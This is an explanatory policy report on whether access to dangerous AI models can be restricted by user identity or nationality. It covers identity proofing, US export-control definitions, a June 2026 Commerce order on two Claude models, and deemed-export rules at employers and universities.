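# Can access to dangerous AI capabilities be restricted by who the user is?

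## What it takes to restrict a model by who the user is

The most capable AI models can do things that help some people but are dangerous in the hands of others, such as finding flaws in software or answering detailed questions about viruses. AI developers and governments have begun to decide who may use these abilities based on nationality, employer or vetting. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, and the company switched both off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Whether anyone can enforce such rules depends on a series of checks, from verifying a user's documents to confirming who is typing.

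There are three ways to restrict access to a dangerous AI capability. A user-level restriction allows some people to use it and bars others, based on identity, nationality, employer or vetting. A capability-level restriction limits what a model will do or is able to do, whoever asks. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Withdrawal means removing a model for all users or not releasing it to anyone.

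Sorting users is attractive because the text of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone planning to alter a virus could ask it. A filter that checks only the text must either refuse the researcher or help the other person.

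Developers can also mix the approaches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes designs from earlier literature. In one, the public gets a model without the dangerous capability, and vetted users reach the full model through a separate, secured connection. In another, everyone uses the same model, and a permission check starts only when a request touches the restricted subject. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: small open models for learners, stronger models for identified users, and the strongest for vetted organisations.

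### What the developer can see

Most leading models are hosted, meaning the developer or a partner runs them in a data centre and users send requests over the internet. Whoever runs the model can cut off access to it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that a government can order a hosted model withdrawn at any time, without notice. Account checks can't restrict an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it.

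People reach a hosted model in several ways. Some use the developer's app. Programmers send requests through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, and identify themselves with a secret key. Companies may buy the same service from a cloud platform. Many people use a model inside another company's product.

In the app, the developer sees an account's email address, means of payment and network address. When access is through an API key, it sees the company that holds the key, which might have a few employees or millions of customers. Companies that never planned to check anyone's citizenship then have to apply any rule about individuals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), therefore advised both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

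### Proving identity

Identity proofing means establishing that an applicant is the real person named in the evidence they offer. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out how US federal agencies should do it. The checker first collects enough documents and details to single out one person, then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. Finally, the checker confirms that the applicant is the person the documents were issued to, for instance by comparing the applicant's face with a photograph.

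Under the guidelines, software that inspects images of documents may accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Automated face comparison may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. These are limits, not measurements of any product, and an impostor would normally have to pass both checks. Forged video is a bigger concern. Temoshok and colleagues write that every type of remote proofing is in some way vulnerable to attacks that feed in forged images, and that the available defences do not cover every case. For the highest level of assurance, they require a trained agent to deal with the applicant at a controlled site.

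Anthropic's check is lighter. Under *Identity verification on Claude*, a user shows a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and sometimes takes a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Since a driver's licence is accepted, a user can pass without showing their nationality.

### Establishing the category

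Even a perfect identity check does not settle whether a rule admits the user. Temoshok and colleagues place decisions about suitability or entitlement outside the scope of their guidelines.

A document can prove who someone is without proving their citizenship or right to work. In the *Lists of Acceptable Documents* (2025), which US employers use to confirm a new employee's right to work, a US passport establishes both identity and work authorisation, while a driver's licence establishes only identity. Even the more secure REAL ID licence, which meets federal standards, does not prove citizenship, because lawfully present non-citizens can hold one. Reason's *In lawsuit over construction raids, DHS official testifies ICE agents can't trust* (2026) reports that a Homeland Security official testified in a lawsuit over immigration raids that agents could not rely on REAL IDs as proof of citizenship.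 The official's department had an interest in that answer, but the testimony was correct on this point.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US passport | Identity, US nationality | Employer, clearance, purpose |
| Foreign passport | Identity, one nationality | Other nationalities, US residence or asylum status |
| US driver's licence | Identity | Usually citizenship |
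| Company registration number | That the company exists | Whether the applicant works there |
| Employer's confirmation | Current job | Nationality, purpose, what happens after the person leaves |

A security clearance does not appear on any of these. The checker needs confirmation from the body that granted it or the employer that relies on it, and needs to be told when it lapses.

Even restricting a model by nationality is complicated, because US export rules also consider immigration status. The rules use the term "foreign person", which broadly means someone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or protected refugee or asylee. The *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security say the rules cover tourists, students, researchers and diplomats in the United States, unless an exemption applies. In the arms regulations,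 eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* also includes foreign governments and companies not organised to do business in the United States. An Iranian engineer with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, while a Canadian engineer on a work visa is. A passport check can clear people with US passports, but it can't show which holders of foreign passports are foreign persons.

Some rules also depend on which foreign country a person belongs to, and different rules can classify a person with two nationalities differently. For dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The arms rules count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. In 2022, the law firm WSGR gave the example of a Haitian citizen who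 later became a Canadian citizen. The dual-use rules treated that person as Canadian, while the arms rules treated them as both Canadian and Haitian. The State Department was then proposing to ignore citizenships that a person had given up.

A Justice Department regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.256*, uses yet another definition. It counts anyone in the United States as a "U.S. person", even a citizen of a country of concern. A Chinese student in Boston without a green card or asylum is therefore a foreign person under one federal rule and a US person under another. Software that reads passports can't resolve this, so somebody has to choose the rule, ask users about their residence and other citizenships, and decide how far to believe the answers.

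### Holding the account to the person

An approved applicant receives a login, which the developer then relies on to recognize them. *Digital Identity Guidelines* calls for tying one or more authenticators, such as a password or a physical security key, to the applicant's proven identity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, recommends hardware keys and suggests that riskier models might be available only on secured terminals inside controlled facilities. These measures make an account harder to pass on, but they don't stop an approved user from typing in somebody else's questions.

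Developers therefore need to monitor how customers use the model after approval. Shah and colleagues borrow their warning signs from banking: network addresses in high-risk countries, a jump in activity beyond the customer's expected needs, and a change in who owns the account. They add that a developer may have to prohibit VPNs, which hide a user's location, before it can rely on network addresses.

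The last step is revocation. A provider can close an account quickly, but this achieves little if the same person can enrol again under another name. To detect this, the provider can search its stored faces for duplicates. The guidelines allow at most one false identification per 1,000 searches. They also require a human to review a match before the provider rejects the applicant because of it, since the match may be the applicant's twin.

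### Identity, eligibility and intent

Identity is who the applicant is, eligibility is whether the rule admits that person, and intent is what the person means to do. No document records intent. Writers sometimes conflate the three. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "know your customer" checks, which banks make on their clients, as a way to verify "identity and intent". A developer can ask for a statement of intended use, as Shah and colleagues suggest, and compare later requests with it, but a dishonest applicant will write a plausible statement.

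So nationality or a clearance serves as a proxy for intent. This is arguably reasonable when the feared user is a foreign state, because states have more power over their own citizens than over other people. Reuters (2026) reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June order by citing possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The State Department likewise holds that vetting employees from certain listed countries reduces diversion, the leakage of controlled goods to people who should not have them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export regulations to be amended*. A clearance is better evidence than a passport, because someone has investigated the holder, who also has a career to lose. Even an identity check alone, which Wybitul prices at under $2 per user, leaves a record for investigators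 and may deter some people.

But nationality reveals very little about any particular person. Almost no citizens of a given country work for its intelligence services, and those services can recruit someone with an acceptable passport to apply. US regulators have partly conceded this. WSGR describes 15 years of changes to the arms rules that shifted attention from past nationality to a person's current "substantive contacts" abroad. One reason was that asking employees about citizenship can break anti-discrimination or human rights law in Australia, Canada and the European Union. When a foreign national's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*. Professional certificates have a different weakness, because Wybitul acknowledges that legitimate researchers lose access in countries that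 don't offer them.

Nationality seems a defensible reason to examine an applicant more closely, but it is a weak sole reason to admit or refuse one. A security clearance can count for more, though it is based only on what investigators knew on a certain date.

### Two illustrations of error

Small error rates can still defeat a check. The numbers in both illustrations here are invented.

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 2% of fraudulent attempts, and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

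1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

An adversary's chance of getting through at least once passes 50% at the 35th attempt. But real attempts cost money and risk exposure, and they are rarely independent. A provider that keeps records of rejected documents, faces and devices will make the hundredth attempt much harder than the first. Other factors left out of the calculation help the adversary. A forgery method that works once may work again, and the holder of one accepted account can sell access to any number of people who never go through the check.

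In the second illustration, 100 of 1,000,000 users are adversaries, and a check catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 95 adversaries and 9,999 legitimate users, 10,094 people in all, so fewer than one in 100 flagged people is an adversary. It misses the other five adversaries. If the provider barred everyone flagged, it would shut out all 9,999 legitimate users. If an employee instead reviewed each case for an hour, the reviews would take about five years of working time.

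Checking fewer legitimate users would produce far fewer false alarms. If the same 100 adversaries were among only 10,000 applicants for one dangerous capability, the check would flag 194 people, and about half would be adversaries. This favours requiring checks for particular subjects rather than for every user. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for all questions about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The flag counts assume that adversaries don't adapt, but a 95% catch rate measured on last year's forgeries may not hold against this year's.

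### What counts as enforcement

No user-level restriction will stop everyone, so enforcement is a matter of degree. Four measures describe it:

1. Who gets through. False acceptance means letting in someone who should be barred, and the count has to include people who borrow or buy an approved account.
2. Who is wrongly barred. False rejection covers failed checks on eligible people, and also eligible people who lack the required document.
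3. What evasion costs, in money, time and risk of punishment, compared with what the capability is worth to the person evading.
4. How fast the developer finds a breach and ends the access.

Improving one measure can worsen another. A stricter threshold for matching faces lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine applicants. The number of people who evade a rule should also be considered alongside the price they paid. A rule that five people a year evade at $1 million each is far more effective than one that five people a year evade for $20 each. The value of closing an account quickly depends on the capability. Closing it after a week may interrupt a long hacking campaign, but it cannot take back dangerous instructions that the user copied on the first day.

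## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models, one of which was open to the general public. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to screen users by nationality, and most users did not get them back until July 1.

### From release to return

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, which anyone could use, is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company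 cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

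Accounts conflict about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

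After two weeks of near-daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign national employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

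On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier against the reported bypass. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. The department can still reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

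### How the letter worked

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that particular exports now need a licence. Export rules normally apply to everyone, through public lists of the items and buyers that require a licence. The letter's requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that precedes an ordinary rule.

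BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A chip company can comply by stopping shipments to those buyers, which it can identify from its orders. Anthropic's letter covered foreign nationals as a class rather than named buyers, and the company had no record of which users were foreign nationals.

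One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency may require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The section names organisations such as Russia's GRU and defines the restricted use quite narrowly, as work on military goods in support of such an organisation. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of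 denial, so Anthropic could not expect to solve its problem by applying for licences for its foreign customers.

Is-informed letters were not new, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Earlier US controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips, and nobody had used export law to control access to a running model. The Biden administration had briefly extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a model, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

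The rule also fitted the reported problem poorly. The bypass worked for anyone who typed the right request, so barring foreign nationals would still have left it open to every American. According to an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, export control was probably just the only legal tool immediately available, and the focus on foreign nationals came with it. Semafor reported that officials did object to Mythos going to partners with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. But a letter about that one company would have dealt with this concern, and would have been much more like the letters about chips.

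### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

Anthropic told its customers that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Lutnick's letter covered a different group of people, since it required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

| User | "Foreign national", read literally | Lutnick's letter |
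|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Texas | Allowed | Allowed |
| US citizen working in Berlin | Allowed | Needs a licence, if remote use is an export |
| Green-card holder in Texas | Barred | Allowed |
| Protected refugee in Texas | Barred | Allowed |
| Canadian on a US work visa | Barred | Needs a licence |
| Company incorporated in France | Unclear | Needs a licence |

The second row follows from the words "any destination worldwide". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter restricts exports by territory as well as by citizenship. An American abroad could therefore fall under it too.

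Boston College notes that "foreign national" is often a synonym for "foreign person", and Lutnick wrote of "foreign national employees" in his second letter. But a company that based its access check on Anthropic's announcement would have shut out green-card holders whom the order allowed to use the models.

Even the precise wording classifies companies in odd ways. Any company incorporated in the United States is a US person, according to North Dakota State University's guide *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?* A Chinese firm's American subsidiary would therefore keep access, but its Chinese employees on work visas would not. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was evaluating the models at the time, lost access.

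### Could Anthropic have sorted its users?

On June 30, Anthropic said it had shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic opposed the order and had an interest in showing how disruptive it was, so this claim needs checking. It is convincing for Fable 5 but less so for Mythos 5.

Anthropic could not see the citizenship or immigration status of an ordinary person using Fable 5 in the app, and even users who had passed its identity check might have shown only a driver's licence. Anthropic could have blocked foreign network addresses that evening, but this would have left the model open to every foreign person inside the United States and to anyone abroad who used a VPN to appear to be there.

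Giving access to any one of those users could have been a violation. The threat of penalties was credible, because BIS had raised its total fines from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to its head (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). A filter that worked for most users would have reduced the risk to national security, but Lutnick's letter made no allowance for partial success. Only full withdrawal was certain to comply, because it kept out every foreign person, but it also barred every eligible American.

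Business customers were even harder to sort by nationality. According to Greenberg Traurig, a customer would have needed to trace staff logins, internal tools and coding environments that call the model, autonomous agents, and software that switches automatically to the newest version. An employee abroad might unknowingly use Fable 5 through a sales platform that passes requests to it. The customer would have had to find every such route and then establish the nationality of each employee and contractor who used it.

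Checking only a company's details could easily miss foreign nationals on its staff, as it would have at Legion LegalTech, a US company based in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 on their cloud platforms. A customer there deals with the platform, and may sell its own product to other companies. To find out who was using the model, Anthropic would have had to ask the platform, which would have had to ask its customer, which might have had to ask its own customers.

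Restricting Mythos 5 by nationality would have been much easier, because Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use it. It could have asked each one to certify which employees were US persons and kept the model running for those people. Ninety minutes on a Friday evening was too short for this, but a week or two might have been enough, at least for organisations that already keep such records. Lutnick's June 26 letter made certification unnecessary by approving organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Access to Mythos 5, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, then depended on a user's employer, and nobody had to establish any individual's nationality.

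More notice would have helped less with Fable 5. Given several weeks, Anthropic could have asked individual users for a passport or green card and required business customers to certify their staff. PixelMind AI (2026), a minor news site, speculated that the company was preparing for checks like these, because a revised privacy policy allowed it to collect images of identity documents from July 8. Anthropic's announcements about the two models do not mention such a plan, and the controls ended before the policy took effect.

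A scheme of this kind would probably have worked acceptably for people with their own accounts, though it would have excluded Americans who had no proof of citizenship on hand. For businesses, it would have relied on what the employer reported. It would have done little to restrict people who reach the model through another company's product, and a few more weeks would not have changed that.

### Is using a model an export?

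Export law covers sending a controlled item abroad and also "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A Fable 5 user sends and receives text over the internet, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The central legal question about Lutnick's order is whether anything has been exported.

For years BIS had answered no to similar questions. In January 2009 it said that the export rules did not apply to renting out computing power over the internet (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). Its reason was that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", a passage that BSA (2023), a software trade association, later quoted to the agency. In 2014 the agency took the same view of software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and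 Security, 2014). Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the agency's website in June 2026.

A third opinion, from 2011, is less helpful to Anthropic. It allowed foreign nationals to maintain a cloud provider's servers without a licence for the customer data stored on them. But their access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence, according to a summary by the Export Compliance Training Institute. Anthropic's foreign researchers may work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. He adds that controlling them would not affect ordinary users, and might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. So the government had its strongest legal case for restricting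 access to the weights, which would have done the least about the danger Lutnick described.

Two arguments could extend the law to ordinary use. One concerns distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the stronger model, giving access to it might amount to releasing it. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from ordinary finished software, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign person that software as a deemed export. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

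The other argument concerns the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and the controlled items include some software for cyberattacks. On Rozenshtein's reading, a sufficiently dangerous answer could arguably count as technology. This argument is the stronger of the two because the answer does reach the user. However, it supports a control on dangerous answers, which a classifier might provide, and doesn't obviously support banning harmless requests, such as asking Fable 5 to edit a letter. Rozenshtein notes that to justify a blanket ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

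Critics also point to a bill in Congress that would seem unnecessary if BIS already had the power to regulate remote access. On January 12, 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Lawler, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The critics have a fair point, but the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in late June, and a bill that has passed only one chamber does not settle the meaning of a law from 2018.

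On June 23 Legion LegalTech sued the government in a Washington court, asking a judge to annul the order and saying that it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export statute, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from government control.

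Legion called the harm from the ban "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, while the case was pending, so an injunction had nothing left to stop. It is unclear how the case ended, and no court is known to have decided whether using a model remotely is an export.

### The government's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order in answer to members' questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. The hearing was about his agency's budget, and his prepared statement did not mention Anthropic. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on an evaluation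 of the risks of letting the model spread.

He said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes the government's own assessments of frontier models. The department has not published the assessment behind the order. Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original version justified a worldwide ban, unless officials had evidence they did not share.

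Kessler also said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether he followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability. Kessler's reply answered only part of the procedural complaint, because it concerned is-informed letters in general and did not explain how the department had met the conditions of the other law that it cited.

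The best argument for the order is speed. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. If he was right, a rule that took months to write would have come too late, so a power that works within hours is worth having. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass also stressed that the department had resolved the matter in two weeks. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted, and Anthropic reported that weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case about this particular bypass.

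Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also complained that the administration makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to all. Kessler partly agreed that policy should move toward such rules. When asked whether the administration would adopt public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

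Until then, Kessler told the committee, companies know that his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they bypass the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Used this way, the licence requirement works even if no one can check users' nationality. A developer that cannot tell foreign users from American ones has to withdraw the model, so the government controls the release itself.

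## Deemed exports: nationality rules inside companies and universities

The deemed export rule required US employers and universities to restrict some technology by nationality long before the order on Anthropic's models. A nationality rule should have its best chance of working with employers, because they have advantages that Anthropic lacked on June 12. They deal with a limited number of people, have those people's papers on file and can usually take weeks to act.

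### What counts as a release

A deemed export can happen without anything being shipped. *Export Controls* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that under the dual-use rules a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. Boston College warns its researchers that a demonstration, briefing or site visit can be enough. The arms rules also cover using a password to let a foreign person view unencrypted technical data. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* argues that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory.

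The deemed-export rule, reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers source code (the version of a program that people write and read) "but not object code" (the version that a computer runs). A foreign engineer can therefore run a program at work without a deemed-export licence, even if access to its source code would require one.

The rule exempts anyone who is not a foreign person, including green-card holders and protected refugees. For everyone else, the employer has to work out which country counts, and the answer can differ between the arms rules and the dual-use rules. The dual-use rules go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Giving that person technology counts as an export to the UK for as long as the residency lasts. Employers can apply this test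 easily, but it also lets someone from a restricted country leave the restricted category by settling in a friendlier country.

Both sets of rules exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so they don't cover much university work. Under the dual-use rules, the researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The arms rules limit the exclusion to accredited US institutions of higher learning. A professor can usually add a foreign student to a project without a licence, but may need one after agreeing to let a sponsor withhold the results.

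### Hiring one engineer

Suppose a company that designs infrared cameras offers a job to a Chinese engineer who has just finished a doctorate in the United States and needs a work visa.

The company first has to classify its sensor designs by looking for a match on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a five-character code. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS, but answers took 201 days on average in fiscal 2023, according to the agency's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. The company needs a deemed-export licence only if sending the same technology to the engineer's home country would require one. Sensor designs that need a licence for China may not need one for Canada, so whether the company needs a licence can depend on which candidate it hires.

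Even in a laboratory full of controlled technology, the engineer could see and use a good deal without a licence:

| What the engineer might encounter | Deemed-export licence for China? |
|---|---|
| Published papers and patent applications | No |
| A finished camera, used without learning how to make it | No |
| The compiled program that runs the camera | No |
| The program's source code, if controlled | Yes |
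| Unpublished drawings of the controlled sensor | Yes |

Next, the employer has to certify on the visa application, form I-129, whether the job will require a licence to release controlled technology. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a research employer's guide to the form, uses infrared cameras and a Chinese national as its example. An employer that answers yes also promises to keep the technology from the engineer until it has the licence. The question is useful because it makes the company classify its technology before the engineer arrives, but the government relies on the company's answer.

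The company then applies to BIS for the licence, describing the technology and the engineer's background, including citizenship and country of origin. BIS returns applications that lack required information, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS Issues New Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons*. Officials at the Defense, Energy and State departments may also review the application. The export rules do not regulate hiring, so in the meantime the company can give the engineer work that doesn't involve controlled technology.

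For some applications, BIS also requires a technology control plan, which explains how the employer will keep controlled technology from people who aren't licensed to receive it. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At the camera company, this could mean keeping the sensor drawings in folders that the engineer's account can't open and doing the controlled design work in a room that the engineer's badge doesn't unlock. Colleagues would need to know which subjects to avoid in casual conversation with the engineer, and someone would have to check the badge and file records against the plan periodically.

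Each of these measures depends on the company knowing where its controlled technology is. It can lock a folder of drawings because it has already decided which drawings are controlled.

### Licences and delays

BIS handles few deemed-export applications. It processed 1,016 deemed-export cases in fiscal 2002, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*, and 942 applications in 2021. By comparison, it reviewed 39,045 other export applications in 2022, according to its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022*. BIS published separate deemed-export statistics for 2018 to 2022, but its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives only a total for all exports.

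About 1,000 applications a year is very few for a country that issued more than 2 million visas to foreign students and scholars in 2019. Most of those people probably study or work on things that need no licence. Some employers may also fail to apply, and the licence counts can't show how many.

Applicants now wait longer. BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, compared with 37,943 applications and 38 days in fiscal 2023. The agency points out that the 2025 average is within the law's 90-day benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its reviews.

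*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group, in which seven of 20 companies complained of delays in deemed-export licences. Companies also described difficulty recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects. The sample is small and the firms want faster licensing, so the survey can't establish how common such delays are. But two thirds of the companies had an export licence of some kind pending for at least three months, which suggests that 62 days is a poor guide to how long some employers wait.

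Some of the waiting for licences achieves nothing. GAO's 2011 report *Export Controls* describes a federal agency that applied for 37 deemed-export licences on Commerce's advice. Commerce took 17 months to process the applications and then told the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

### Who checks the employers

After BIS grants a licence, it relies heavily on the employer to follow the conditions. In 2002, GAO recommended that Commerce monitor whether companies and universities did so. Nine years later, GAO found that Commerce still had no programme for this and was not using immigration data to enforce the rule. *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023), a memorandum from the Commerce Department's inspector general, reports that a senior BIS official later said the agency had carried out the 2002 recommendations. The inspector general's office did not verify this claim.

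Reviews of universities have found weak checking more often than actual violations. *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) noted that a GAO investigation that year did not identify any violations. In 2020 GAO found gaps in some universities' risk assessments, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. In 2022 it found that Commerce had not identified any risk factors for choosing which universities to visit. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities, but used only one factor.

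The 2006 result is weak evidence that universities comply, because if nobody routinely inspects laboratories, few violations will turn up whether or not researchers follow the rule. Around the same time, US counterintelligence officials believed that a significant amount of protected technology was leaving the country each year after its release to foreign nationals, but GAO, which reported their view, gave no figure.

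The government may learn of a violation when an employer finds it in an internal audit and reports it, or when a colleague or competitor sends a tip. To encourage both kinds of report, BIS announced in fiscal 2023 that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and it offered incentives to people who report others. It had also assigned a special agent to each of 29 universities. This system can catch careless employers who keep good records, but it is much less likely to catch an employee who privately explains a design to a friend.

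The government has also chosen not to apply the rule to some of its most closely guarded technology. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China but left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement. Companies can therefore share the related technology and source code with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence under that rule, though sending it on to China without authorisation is still illegal. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024) reports that officials judged that access to foreign talent would do more for national security than requiring a licence would. Public commenters largely agreed, warning that licences would interfere with recruitment and force out experienced employees.

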